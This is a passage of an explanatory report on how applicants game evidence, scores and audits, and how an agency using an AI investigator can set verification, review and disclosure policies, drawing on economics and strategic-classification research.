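If an investigator knew how much evidence the applicant could choose from, it could correctly discount the evidence it was shown. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory experiment to test whether people do this. A sender saw a set of true but imperfect signals and could show some of them to a receiver, up to a limit of either one or three. The set contained 10 signals, 50 signals, or only as many as the sender could show. The receiver guessed the underlying state, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

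In theory, the sender shows the best signals, and the receiver learns less from them as the set they are chosen from grows, until eventually they reveal nothing. Senders mostly did this, though a minority held back their best signals when the true state was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. Receivers became more sceptical as the set grew, but not enough. They made mistakes of similar size whether the sender had picked the best signals or left some slots empty. Picking the best signals did more damage overall because it was much more common.

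The receivers knew how many signals the sender had. An agency usually doesn't know how many accountants an applicant has tried, so selection may well mislead it more than it misled them. Researchers would have to test separately whether a language model discounts selected evidence better than people do.

Farina and colleagues also consider a rule that requires senders to fill every slot. The rule changes little when the set is large, because senders already fill the slots with good signals. A form with ten compulsory attachments has the same weakness if the applicant chooses what to attach.

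### Registering every test in advance

Medical researchers address this problem by registering each trial before it starts. If the agency knows about all five reviews and sees the results, it can multiply their likelihood ratios as usual. A fraudulent applicant typically passes two or three of the five reviews. Even three clean and two adverse results have a combined ratio of 1.8³ × 0.2², or 0.23, which raises the probability of fraud from 20% to 52%. An applicant who registers one review and passes it gets the full ratio of 1.8.

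The register doesn't need to contain the results. Henry and Ottaviani note that hiding results changes nothing if the applicant can prove each result and the agency knows how long the research lasted. An agency that knows of five reviews and receives one clean report can assume the other four were adverse, so an applicant with more clean reports has good reason to send them.

However, someone other than the applicant has to make the entries. Otherwise the applicant could try five accountants in secret and then register a review by the one who found no problems. An agency could require accountants to record each engagement before they begin, and accept only reports that match an entry. Registration would still let applicants stop after a lucky run, but some tests, described in a later section, keep their error rates no matter when the applicant stops.

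Registration can also do harm. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares public and private testing of a product already on sale. The company and the regulator both want to withdraw an unsafe product, but the company tolerates more risk. Suppose the regulator withdraws the product if the probability that it is safe falls below 80%, and the company would withdraw it only below 30%. The probability is now 85%, and it gradually falls as long as tests find nothing conclusive.

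If testing is public, the company may stop at 80% to keep the product on sale, and then nobody finds out whether it is dangerous. If testing is private, the company can safely continue, and it reports its findings only if they convince it to withdraw the product. The regulator can therefore take silence as mildly good news. Herresthal proves that private testing is better for both sides when their standards are far apart and the regulator is inclined enough to keep the product. When the standards are closer, the company tests just as much in public, so secrecy only helps it hide results, and a register helps the regulator.

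The benefit of privacy depends on the company wanting to withdraw an unsafe product. A fraudulent applicant does not want to, and would never volunteer the damaging result. Herresthal's argument therefore gives little reason to keep tests private in cases of deliberate fraud, though it does apply to licence holders who may discover a fault in their own product.

### What verification can establish

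Verification can show that a document is authentic and that its statements are correct. Without it, an applicant could forge an accountants' report. Verification also makes selection harder, since the applicant has to find or pay for real evidence that looks favorable. But it can't show how many other documents exist or why the applicant chose this one.

The choice of documents can matter more than their authenticity. Suppose an agency wants three real monthly bank statements, and each month is as likely to look clean as an accountant's review, independently of the other months. If applicants can send any three from the past year, 98% of fraudulent applicants can find three clean statements. If the agency names the three months, only 12.5% can. Naming the months raises the likelihood ratio of three clean statements from 1.02 to 5.8, but 27% of honest applicants will then have at least one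 bad month to explain.

An AI investigator can make such requests with little effort, and it can ask an accountant directly whether the applicant mentioned any earlier reviews. But it can't always choose the evidence, because some records exist only if the applicant commissions them. Even a well-designed rule may then have to accept some mistakes. In a model by Vravosinos, the decision-maker can both test applicants and ask them for evidence, yet the best rule still rewards some unworthy applicants without testing them because they have so much evidence in their favour.

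## Can scores and checks be designed so that gaming does not pay?

An agency can choose how many points each fact is worth, in what order to check the facts, how often to verify each claim, and what happens to applicants it catches gaming the process. The right choices can leave applicants worse off for gaming, although these choices usually burden honest applicants too.

### Raising the bar

Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced the standard model, strategic classification, in a 2016 paper of that name. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) summarises it as a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a scoring rule. Applicants then change their features, the facts that the rule scores, if approval is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The decision-maker anticipates this best response when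 choosing the rule.

Suppose a licence score gives 3 points per unit of income and 4 per unit of savings, and the agency approves at 60. Each applicant can change income by $a$ and savings by $b$ as long as $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is at most 2. The best response is to change the figures in proportion to their weights. The largest such change is 1.2 in income and 1.6 in savings, which adds 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 points. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 therefore presents a score of exactly 60.

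The usual remedy is to raise the pass mark from 60 to 70, to offset the 10 points that gaming can add. Nobody with a true score below 60 can then pass. But an applicant with a true score of 65, who deserves the licence, will now be refused it unless they game the score.

Raising the bar also fails when a feature has a ceiling. If the question is whether the applicant holds a professional qualification, the best possible answer is "yes", and a dishonest applicant can give it too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses the case where honest applicants are already at the ceiling. Any bar they can reach also lets in everyone who games, and a higher bar keeps everyone out. If no more than half of the applicants are qualified, the agency can do no better with this feature than refuse everybody.

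In earlier models, the recommended response is then to give the feature less weight or drop it. This also hurts honest applicants. A lender that ignores self-reported assets because people can invent them will turn away a low-income applicant who really has savings.

### Passing tests one at a time

An investigator usually checks one thing after another, which can make gaming easier. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. One test requires $4b - 3a$ to be at least 1, and the other requires $a$ to be at least 1. Raising $a$ to pass the second test therefore makes the first harder to pass.

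To pass both tests at once, the applicant has to raise both features to 1, which costs $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can raise $b$ to 0.25, pass the first test, and then raise $a$ to 1, for a total cost of 1.25. This works because nobody reruns the first test, which the applicant would by then fail badly.

Cohen and colleagues call this zig-zagging and prove that the saving can be arbitrarily large. If one test rewards a high value of some feature and the other rewards a low value, an applicant may be able to pass the tests one at a time for a total cost of 3, when passing both at once would cost 300. The saving disappears if raising any feature never hurts the applicant in any test.

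Some European banks legally do something similar. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, explain that banks must hold enough capital relative to their total assets, and enough liquid assets to cover a month's cash outflows. Holding more liquid assets makes the liquidity test easier to pass but adds to total assets, which makes the capital test harder. Banks report capital quarterly and liquidity monthly, and some have cut their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter and replenished them afterwards. The European Central Bank responded by raising the capital requirement for six banks.

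An AI investigator could face the same tactic when it checks applications for a grant meant for firms that are poor enough to need help but solvent enough to survive. An applicant could move cash out before the check on need and back in before the check on solvency. An investigator that ticks conditions off a list, like the agents in Ko and colleagues' tests, would record both conditions as satisfied. The simplest protection is to ask for both figures as of the same date.

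### When testing in sequence is better

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agency that never wants to approve an unqualified applicant should run its tests in sequence, even though zig-zagging seems to be a reason to run them all at once. Such an agency raises the bar on every test by the applicant's whole gaming budget. An unqualified applicant fails at least one of the true criteria and can't reach the raised bar for it, whatever order the tests come in. Some qualified applicants also fall short of the raised bars and have to game to pass. Testing in sequence lets them pass with a smaller gaming budget, so more of them get through.

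Their proof wrongly assumed that the best raised tests keep the original weights on each feature. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) found cases where other weights work better, and proved the conclusion another way. They also showed that a known, fixed order of tests is at least as good as a random one. Adding a third test doesn't help, since the raised tests already keep out every unqualified applicant and another test only adds to the burden on qualified ones.

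The agency could do better still by offering two procedures that use different tests in different orders. Neither accepts an unqualified applicant, and together they accept every qualified one. Qiu and Shan suggest that a chatbot could ask applicants about their circumstances and assign each to the right procedure.

These results depend on qualified applicants being willing to game the tests. If they present their true figures, they pass only if they meet every raised threshold, and the order of the tests makes no difference. A tax agency would hardly want honest people to inflate their figures, so it would gain little from testing in sequence.

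The answer changes when applicants invest, that is, really improve instead of faking. Qiu and Shan prove that the agency should then test everything at once and set the bars at the true criteria, so that anyone who passes is qualified. If the tests came in a known order, an applicant could zig-zag, making real changes to pass each test in turn, and still end up unqualified, as in Cohen and colleagues' example. A random order that the agency keeps secret works as well as simultaneous testing, provided the criteria don't conflict too strongly.

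### Making improvement pay

Applicants can often choose between improving and gaming, and gaming usually takes less effort. Huang and colleagues study whether a series of tests can make improving the better choice. Their applicant moves between levels, and each higher level has a higher standard and a larger reward. At each level the classifier can promote, demote or abstain, and it abstains more often when its estimate is less certain. If it estimates a 90% probability that the applicant meets the standard, it promotes with a probability of 58%, demotes with 6% and abstains with 36%. At 50% it always abstains.

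Improvement has an advantage over gaming because it lasts. In the main simulation, a unit of improvement costs 0.80 and a unit of gaming costs 0.75, but applicants keep 90% of their real ability from one round to the next. An applicant who has honestly reached an ability of 2 therefore needs to replace only 0.2 each round, at a cost of 0.16. An applicant with no real ability has to fake the full 2 every round, at a cost of 1.50.

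Huang and colleagues prove that if the steps between levels are small enough, an applicant who only improves does better in the long run than one who only games. The result assumes that each applicant looks only one round ahead, and it can fail if gaming is much easier than improving or the rewards are very large. In simulations of applicants who mostly gamed, a little improvement on their part made the classifier less accurate, because it helped them reach more levels and cheat there.

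A ladder like this could suit a trader whose licence gradually covers more activities, or a borrower whose credit limit rises over time. It does nothing about someone who makes one false refund claim and disappears.

### Making faking risky

So far the agency has controlled only the scores and the tests. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let it verify claims. The agency chooses an audit profile, which sets a detection rate for each feature that applicants can fake and a penalty for applicants caught faking. The agency commits to this profile, which applicants know before they act.

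Let approval be worth $u_+$ to the applicant, refusal 0, and getting caught $u_-$, which is zero or negative. Getting caught then costs $\Delta = u_+ - u_-$, because the applicant loses the approval and may pay a penalty as well. Let $c_j$ be the cost of faking enough of feature $j$ to reach the bar, and $p_j$ the probability that the agency detects it. Faking is worth

$u_+ - c_j - p_j\Delta$

to the applicant. If the cheapest honest way to reach the bar costs $h$, the best honest alternative is worth $u_+ - h$, or 0 if $h$ is more than the approval is worth. Faking therefore doesn't pay when

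$p_j\Delta \ge D_j, \quad \text{where } D_j = \min(h, u_+) - c_j$

The gaming rent $D_j$ is how much more the applicant gains from gaming than from the best honest alternative, before accounting for the risk of getting caught. To deter gaming, the detection rate times the loss from getting caught must be at least $D_j$.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, approval is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so $\Delta$ is 2. An applicant who falls just short of the bar can raise their income or fake a higher one, can earn a credential but not fake it, and can fake their assets but not improve them. The table gives the total cost of each route, including the expected loss from getting caught.

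| Route to approval | Cost with no checks | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection | Detection rate that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Really raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 20% |

When faked assets have a 5% chance of being detected, faking them is the applicant's cheapest option, but at 40% the same applicant earns the credential instead. How easy a feature is to game therefore depends partly on how the agency checks it. With enough checking, the lender can use self-reported assets in its score again.

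The last column shows that a 40% detection rate is more than is needed to deter this applicant, but it is about right for a more determined fraudster who has invented a business. That person can't earn the credential, so their honest alternative is worth 0. Their rent from faking assets is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and deterring them takes a detection rate of 40%, at which point they give up instead of improving.

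The rents also depend on the score. If the lender doubles the weight on assets, an applicant equally far below the bar needs to fake only half as much. The cost of faking falls to 0.1, the rent of the applicant with an honest alternative rises to 0.5, and the necessary detection rate rises from 20% to 25%. An agency that gives more weight to a fakeable feature should therefore check it more often.

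### What this means for a stopping rule

A stopping rule can unintentionally reduce a detection rate to zero. In the running example, the investigator approves an applicant without opening the bank records if three cheap checks come back clean, so an applicant who can forge those results won't be caught by the records. Opening the records exposes 90% of fraudulent applicants, so the investigator would have to open them in 22% of files with three clean checks to reach a detection rate of 20%.

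A stopping rule based on the value of information gives the investigator no reason to keep searching for the sake of deterrence, because it leaves out the gaming that the prospect of a check deters in other cases. An agency that wants deterrence has to add it to the rule, for example through deep reviews that go ahead even when the ordinary rule would end the search.

Earlier work on audits in strategic classification addressed different questions. According to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, Andrew Estornell and colleagues examined in a 2021 paper which applicants an agency should inspect on a limited budget when it only corrects the false reports it finds. In a 2023 paper, Estornell and colleagues added fines and examined how to steer applicants towards real improvement. They found that using part of the audit budget to subsidize improvement can be worthwhile.

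The credential example shows why a subsidy might work. If it cut the cost of the credential from 0.6 to 0.3, the rent from faking assets would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and a detection rate of 5% would be enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's own contribution is to set a detection rate for each feature and to choose the penalty separately.

### Why some gaming remains

Applicants differ in how much they lose if the agency catches them. A licensed accountant may lose a career, while somebody using an invented identity may lose little beyond the approval. A detection rate high enough to deter the accountant may therefore not deter the impostor.

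Suppose 100 applicants would each gain a rent of 0.4 from gaming. If caught, 50 of them would lose 4, 30 would lose 2, and 20 would lose only the approval, which is worth 1. Deterring these groups takes detection rates of 10%, 20% and 40% respectively. Suppose also that the agency gains 10 for each applicant it deters and spends 15 on each percentage point of detection.

Raising the check rate from zero to 10% costs 150 and gains 500. Raising it to 20% costs another 150 and gains 300. Going from 20% to 40% would cost 300 and gain only 200, so the agency should stop at 20% and accept that 20 applicants will still game. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this result and conclude that remaining gaming doesn't show that the audits have failed. If the agency also values catching gamers, the best rate can be higher or lower.

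The applicants who still game the system are those with the least to lose, which is a concern if AI makes invented identities easier to produce. Heavier penalties won't deter people the agency can't find, so to deter them it has to raise the detection rate or make faking more expensive.

### Choosing which claims to check

When each applicant can fake only one feature, the agency should add its next check to the feature where deterring fakers brings the most benefit per dollar. This may not be the feature that applicants exaggerate most.

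The problem is much harder when applicants can fake several features, because if the agency checks only one, they can fake another. Suppose the agency can thoroughly check at most three features. One group of applicants can fake income and assets, another can fake income and rent, and a third can fake assets and rent. Four other groups can all fake their number of dependants, and each has a different second feature it could fake instead.

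More groups can then fake the number of dependants than any other feature. But checking it and two of the second features deters only two groups, while checking income, assets and rent deters three. So the agency has to compare whole combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They prove this by showing that it includes the well-known hard problem of finding, in a network, the group of a given size with the most links between its members. If there are only a few features, a computer can still find the exact answer, however many applicants there are.

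The difficulty also depends on a fixed limit on checks. If the agency can instead buy as many checks as it wants at a set price, and cares only about deterrence, there is an efficient way to plan them. Automated checks may therefore simplify planning, because an agency can buy more computing time far more easily than it can hire more inspectors.

### How much checking is too much?

Checks sometimes flag honest people. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are honest and already qualify. The other 20 cannot get approved honestly but can fake their assets for 0.2, as in the lending example. Suppose also that a check is a tenth as likely to flag an honest applicant as to catch a fraudulent one. The results follow from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula.

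| Detection rate | Applicants who fake | Fakers approved | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 1.6 | 82.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 96.8 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 93.6 |

At a 40% checking rate, faking is no longer worthwhile, and everyone who would have faked gives up. Checking more than that only harms honest applicants, who would also stop applying if the risk of a wrongful penalty became high enough. The agency should therefore aim for the lowest rate that deters gaming. But in this example, checking too little is much worse than checking too much, so an agency that is unsure of the rent should probably choose a higher rate.

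The sudden improvement at 40% occurs because all the fraudulent applicants have the same rent. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulation with varied applicants, the benefit still rises to a single peak and then falls. They tested the model only on simulated applicants, not on an agency's records.

The agency can also get the same deterrence from fewer checks and a heavier penalty. A detection rate of 8% with a loss of 10 deters as much as 40% with a loss of 2. With the heavier penalty, the agency wrongly flags 0.64 honest applicants instead of 3.2, but each loses five times as much. If the harm to a wrongly accused person grows with the square of the loss, the total harm is five times as large. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a private firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and few checks. An agency that counts the harm will check more and punish less.

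Their model assumes that the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie. If large lies are easier to catch, applicants may tell several small ones. Suppose the agency catches one large fake 40% of the time and a fake half that size only 10% of the time. If detections are independent, an applicant who splits the fake between two features gets caught only 19% of the time. An investigator that judges each discrepancy separately would be vulnerable to this, so it should also consider the discrepancies together.

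The model also assumes that applicants know the detection rate. If they underestimate it, the checks deter less than the model predicts. Tax audits give some evidence on how people respond to the risks they perceive.

### Learning when only some outcomes are visible

To set the right detection rate, an agency has to know how much applicants gain by gaming, and to set the right score, it has to know which features predict honesty. It can learn both from past cases only if it finds out how those cases turned out.

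A lender learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Researchers call this apple tasting, because the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) adds applicants who try to game the lender's decision. The lender must then learn only from approved applicants, who had a reason to alter their figures.

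Their method raises the bar by the applicants' gaming budget, as in the licence example, and learns only from cases that can't have been gamed. Applicants who game do no more than necessary, so their scores land exactly on the bar. If the bar is 70, a score of 70 could come from anyone with a true score between 60 and 70, but a score of 78 must be genuine. Harris and colleagues prove that if a constant fraction of applicants game and the lender learns from everyone, its estimates stay wrong no matter how many cases it collects.

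Discarding the doubtful cases slows learning, especially when there are many features. With enough applicants, the total loss compared with the best fixed rule for truthful applicants grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants. This loss is also multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The lender could instead approve everyone for a while, so that nobody has a reason to game, and then set the rule from what it has learned. This avoids the exponential factor, but the loss grows faster with the number of applicants. It would also be dangerous for a refund agency, because news of it would attract people who would not otherwise have applied.

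An agency that looks for fraud often has less information than a lender. A lender eventually learns that a loan is bad when the borrower stops paying, but a fraudulent refund may look the same as an honest one forever. If the agency never re-examines approved cases, it finds fraud only among the applicants it refused.

The running example shows how badly this can go. Suppose 1,000 people apply each year, 200 of them are fraudulent, and forged documents again pass 85% of checks, which the investigator doesn't know. Appeals later reveal the truth about every refused applicant, but the agency treats every approved applicant as honest. Each year it uses the share of applicants it found to be fraudulent the year before as the new starting probability of fraud.

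| Year | Fraud rate the agency assumes | Clean results before approval | Fraudulent applicants approved | Fraudulent applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 | 123 | 77 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1 | 170 | 30 |
| 3 | 3% | 0 | 200 | 0 |

By the third year, the assumed fraud rate is so low that an investigator looking one check ahead approves everyone without running any checks. The agency's recorded fraud falls to zero, although the applicants have not changed. Without the forging, the same procedure would be fairly harmless. The agency would find 175 of the 200 fraudulent applicants, assume a rate of 17.5%, and continue to require three clean results.

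Harris and colleagues' method of trusting only scores well above the bar wouldn't solve this problem. It assumes that applicants can game their scores only to a limited extent and do so no more than they have to. Somebody who can forge a perfect file with no extra effort will look just like the best honest applicants.

The agency therefore has to reopen some of the cases it approved. It approved 706 applicants in the first year. If it fully re-examined a random tenth of them, it would expect to find about 12 frauds, which implies about 120 among all the approvals. Adding the 77 frauds it already knew about gives an estimate close to the true total of 200. The sample must include files that look clean, because an investigator that reopens only suspicious ones would again miss the successful forgeries.

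## Should the stopping rule be announced, randomised or kept secret?

Reopening a random sample of clean files can also discourage forgery if applicants expect it. The agency has to decide how often to do these deep reviews and how much to tell applicants about them.

### The inspection game

Suppose 900 honest applicants have files that satisfy the ordinary stopping rule. Another 300 people don't qualify, but each could forge a file that looks just as good. Approval is worth 100 to a forger, and forging costs 20. A deep review costs the agency 6 and detects 60% of forgeries. A forger who is caught loses the approval and pays a penalty of 300. As before, a false approval costs the agency 100. The agency doesn't count penalties as income.

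If the agency never reviews clean files, each forger gains 80, so all 300 forge. A quarter of the 1,200 clean files are then forgeries, and a review saves 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 15 on average. That is more than it costs, so the agency would do better to review every file.

If the agency reviews every file, a forger's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 300 − 20 = −160, so nobody forges. The agency then finds nothing and would do better to stop reviewing, so neither policy is an equilibrium.

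Game theorists call this an inspection game, and in its equilibrium both sides act at random. Let $q$ be the probability that a clean file gets a deep review. A forger expects

$100 - 20 - 0.6q\,(100 + 300) = 80 - 240q$

which is zero when $q$ is one third. The agency, for its part, is indifferent about reviewing when 10% of clean files are forgeries, because a review then saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, exactly its cost. In equilibrium, therefore, 100 of the 300 people forge and the agency reviews a third of the files. The reviews cost it 2,000 and the 80 forgers it misses cost it 8,000.

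Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 300 to 700, the agency halves its reviews to one file in six, and 100 people still forge. But if AI halves the cost of a review, only 47 people forge. The number of potential forgers doesn't affect how many people forge either, as long as it exceeds 100. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article from 1986, describes the same result in a model of tax evasion by Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde. When more taxpayers are willing to cheat, the tax agency has more reason to audit, so each of them cheats less often and the total amount of cheating stays the same.

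### What commitment adds

If the agency commits in advance to a publicly announced review rate just above one third, nobody forges. The agency then reviews about 300 honest files at a cost of about 1,800, compared with a total loss of 10,000 in the equilibrium without commitment.

It reviews almost the same share of files in both cases. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this holds generally for games of this kind. An inspector who can commit should choose the same random rate as one who can't, but commitment leads the other side to obey the rules. Without commitment, the inspector reviews only if there is enough forgery to make it worthwhile, whereas a committed inspector reviews at the chosen rate regardless.

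At exactly one third, a forger is indifferent, and von Stengel's result assumes that indifferent people comply. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the opposite, that applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit limited to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Under their assumption, an exactly optimal audit policy may not exist, because the agency can gain by moving ever closer to a threshold but loses if it reaches it. In practice, it can review slightly more than a third of files. Das and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing what people claim, so a fixed, published rate is good enough.

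### Why random checks can beat certain ones

Economists call the wider problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a borrower who knows how much a project earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only if the borrower reports earning too little to pay it.

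But the lender doesn't need to audit every bad report to keep the borrower honest. Suppose the project earns either 100 or 40, the borrower owes 60 in the good case and 20 in the bad one, and a borrower caught lying keeps nothing. After a good result, an honest borrower keeps 40, while one who falsely reports a bad result keeps 80 if there is no audit. Auditing half of the bad reports therefore makes lying no better than honesty for a borrower who doesn't mind risk, and even fewer audits are enough for a cautious one. Townsend proves that random audits can make one side better off without hurting the other, and he calls this a major criticism of the non-random contracts that take up most of his paper.

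Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that some random auditing is optimal in very general circumstances, and that the auditor should reward people who are found to have told the truth. Kim Border and Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion about taxes. In Caltech's account, their ideal agency audits low reported incomes more often than high ones and pays a rebate to anyone whom an audit finds honest. Border didn't expect rebates to become law, and he doubted that it was fair to pay only some honest people, chosen at random.

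A large claim is the investigator's equivalent of a low reported income, because a false one gains the applicant more. If approval were worth only 50 to a forger and nothing else changed, a review rate of 14% would be enough. An agency can therefore set lower review rates for smaller claims and spare most people making small claims a review.

### The temptation to stop checking

Checks that successfully deter lying look wasteful because they catch no one. Reinganum and Wilde studied a tax agency that audits everyone who reports an income below some cutoff and nobody above it. People with higher incomes report at least the cutoff, so the agency audits only people who had no reason to lie. It must keep auditing them, or people with higher incomes will start reporting less than the cutoff.

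The agency with the deep reviews has the same problem. It spends 1,800 a year on them and finds no forgeries, so a manager looking for savings would cut them first. Once applicants noticed, all 300 potential forgers would forge, and the agency would lose 30,000 a year.

Randomness makes it harder to hold the agency to its promise. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. An agency that announced it would review 33% of files but reviewed only 20% might go undetected for a while.

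Some economists have therefore dropped the assumption of commitment. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, start from the fact that taxpayers, unlike most offenders, first have to report their own behaviour, so the agency may do better to be more suspicious of some reports than others. In their work with Graetz, the agency audits only when the returns it has received make an audit worthwhile. Some people with high incomes then report low ones, and the agency audits some of the low reports, much as in the equilibrium above.

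Delegation is one way to restore commitment. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can do as well as with full commitment if it hands audit policy to a manager whose pay follows a simple formula based on public totals. The government can't achieve this by committing to the same totals itself. An agency might, for instance, judge its review team by whether it completed the announced share of reviews rather than by how many forgeries it found.

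Ordinary code could also help by drawing a random number for each clean file and recording it, so that an outside auditor can compare the record with the announced rate. The language model shouldn't make the draw, because an applicant's documents could influence it. But people who can change the code or cut the budget could still break the promise.

### Many targets and few inspections

Applicants can often choose among several kinds of fraud, and the agency can't inspect them all. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses this problem using a hospital that wants to stop employees from misusing patients' records. The hospital can inspect only one of many possible targets. It chooses and publishes the probability of inspecting each target and how heavily it will punish violations. Punishment also hurts the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive. The employee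 then picks the most attractive target.

Suppose a fraudster can make one of two false claims, worth 60 and 30, and the agency can inspect only one claim. If a caught fraudster loses only the money claimed, the agency's best policy is to inspect the larger claim two thirds of the time, and the fraudster can still expect to gain 20 from either claim. If there is also a punishment of about 42.4, the agency can deter both claims by inspecting the larger one 59% of the time and the smaller one 41%.

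Blocki and colleagues compute a policy by finding, for each target, the best policy under which the attacker would choose that target, and then keeping the best of these. Each calculation is awkward because the inspection probabilities and the punishment are multiplied together. The exact answer may be irrational, as in the example, where the smallest sufficient punishment is $30\sqrt{2}$. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best policy as the agency wants.

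*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each examine only certain targets, for example because they lack the expertise or authority to examine others. An AI investigator that can read any document but can't demand bank records is limited in the same way.

### When forgers overload the reviewers

A limit on the number of inspections also makes each applicant's chance of being inspected depend on what the others do. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, begin with two taxpayers and an agency that can audit only one. If both report a low income, each is less likely to be audited, an effect they call congestion. They find that when the budget is too small for the audits the agency would like to make, the usual result is that everyone who can gain by cheating does so. The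 IRS faced such a shortage in 1979, when, according to figures they cite, its computer matching found 9.4 million cases of under-reported income and it investigated 3.6 million.

Suppose the agency in the example can make at most 300 deep reviews a year. If nobody forges, those reviews cover a third of the 900 files, which is just enough to deter everyone. But if all 300 potential forgers submit forged files, the reviews cover only a quarter of 1,200 files, and each forger expects to gain 20. Forging is therefore worthwhile if enough others do it. A group that used AI to file 1,500 forged applications would cut the review rate to 12.5% and expect to gain 50 on each.

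Promising a fixed number of reviews is therefore weaker than promising a fixed rate. To keep the rate at one third even if all 300 forge, the agency needs capacity for 400 reviews, although it will use only 300 if the threat works. Yim (2009), in *Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, looks for the smallest budget that can support a given audit probability, because an oversized reserve ties up money that the agency could use elsewhere. The reserve matters most for the parts of a review that need people. If the agency runs out of reviewers, it could hold some approvals until they catch up, but honest applicants would have to wait.

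### How often should a deep review happen?

For files on which the search would otherwise have ended, the deterrence condition from the previous section becomes

$q \times \text{detection rate} \times (100 + \text{penalty}) \ge 100 - \text{cost of forging}$

The table shows how the necessary review rate changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Cost of forging | Detection rate | Penalty | Review rate needed |
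|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 60% | 300 | 33% |
| Lighter penalty | 20 | 60% | 100 | 67% |
| No penalty | 20 | 60% | 0 | Impossible |
| Cheaper forging | 1 | 60% | 300 | 41% |
| Forgeries that are harder to detect | 20 | 30% | 300 | 67% |
| Both cheaper and harder to detect | 1 | 30% | 300 | 83% |

If AI cuts the cost of forging from 20 to 1, the agency has to review 41% of clean files instead of 33%. Even if forging were free, the agency would have to review only 42%. Forgeries that are harder to detect are a much bigger problem. If a deep review caught fewer than 20% of them, the agency couldn't deter forgers even by reviewing every file. A deep review should therefore draw on records that the applicant doesn't control.

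A forger who faces no penalty expects to gain 20 even if review is certain, because four forgeries in ten get through. An applicant with an invented identity is in roughly this position. If all 300 forgers are of this kind, the agency should still review every clean file, since each review saves 15 on average and costs 6. It would block 180 of the forgers, but it shouldn't expect fewer to try the following year.

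### Does secrecy help?

The agency could instead hide its rule so that applicants don't know what to forge. Caltech reported that in 1986 the IRS kept secret the formula it used to choose returns for audit. Blocki and colleagues prefer to publish the rule, following a principle from computer security that a system should remain secure even when attackers know how it works.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows how hiding a rule can backfire. In its model, an agency adjusts its rule as it learns from its mistakes, and applicants who can't see the current rule respond to past ones.

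Suppose applicants can add up to 10 points to their scores, and the pass mark was 60 last year and is 70 now. If the agency announces the new mark, an applicant with a true score of 55 can't reach it and has no reason to inflate the score, so the agency sees the true score. If the agency hides the new mark, the same applicant aims for last year's mark, raises the score to 60 and is refused. The agency then learns less from the case, because a 60 could have come from anyone with a true score between 50 and 60.

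In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the agency's mistakes by the number of different true profiles that can lead to the same presented one. Applicants' long memories can also multiply mistakes, by a factor of about ten if applicants give each past rule 90% of the weight of the one that followed it. Both are worst-case results for rules without randomness, so they don't show that secrecy always makes things worse. They also assume that applicants know the past rules, so they don't cover a rule that never leaks.

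Applicants can work out a secret rule if they can keep trying. Suppose an investigator secretly gives a deep review to every claim above a threshold between 0 and 1,000. A group that can file repeatedly and tell which claims were reviewed can halve the remaining range each time, so after ten claims it knows the threshold to within 1. An agency can slow this by linking related applications and limiting resubmissions. Random review at a known rate has no threshold to discover.

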